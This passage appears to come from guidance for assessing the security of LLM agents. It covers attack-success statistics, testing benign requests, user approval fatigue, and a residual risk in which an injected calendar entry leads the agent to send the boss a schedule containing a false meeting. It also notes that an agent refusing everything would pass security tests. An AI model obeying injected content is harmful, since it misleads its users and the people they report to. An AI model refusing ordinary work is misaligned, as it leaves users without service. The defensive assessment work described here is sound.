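Where protection depends on a model's judgement, the assessor should report the attack success rate and the number of attempts. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If an attacker learns from earlier failures, the attempts aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

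The assessor then runs ordinary requests without injections and records how many the agent completes, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every security test. The request to follow the instructions in an email needs particular attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a user who has to approve dozens of messages may stop reading them, so the assessor should count the approvals required in a normal day.

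A design that passes all these tests can still let an injected calendar entry put a false meeting in the schedule that goes to the boss. No check in the table stops this, because the tool, the recipient and the source are all correct. The owner can have the agent show the user a draft first, which takes time, or accept the risk for routine messages. The assessor should record the risk and the owner's choice. If the owner later adds a tool, such as a web reader, the earlier pass doesn't cover the new version until the assessor has traced the new paths.
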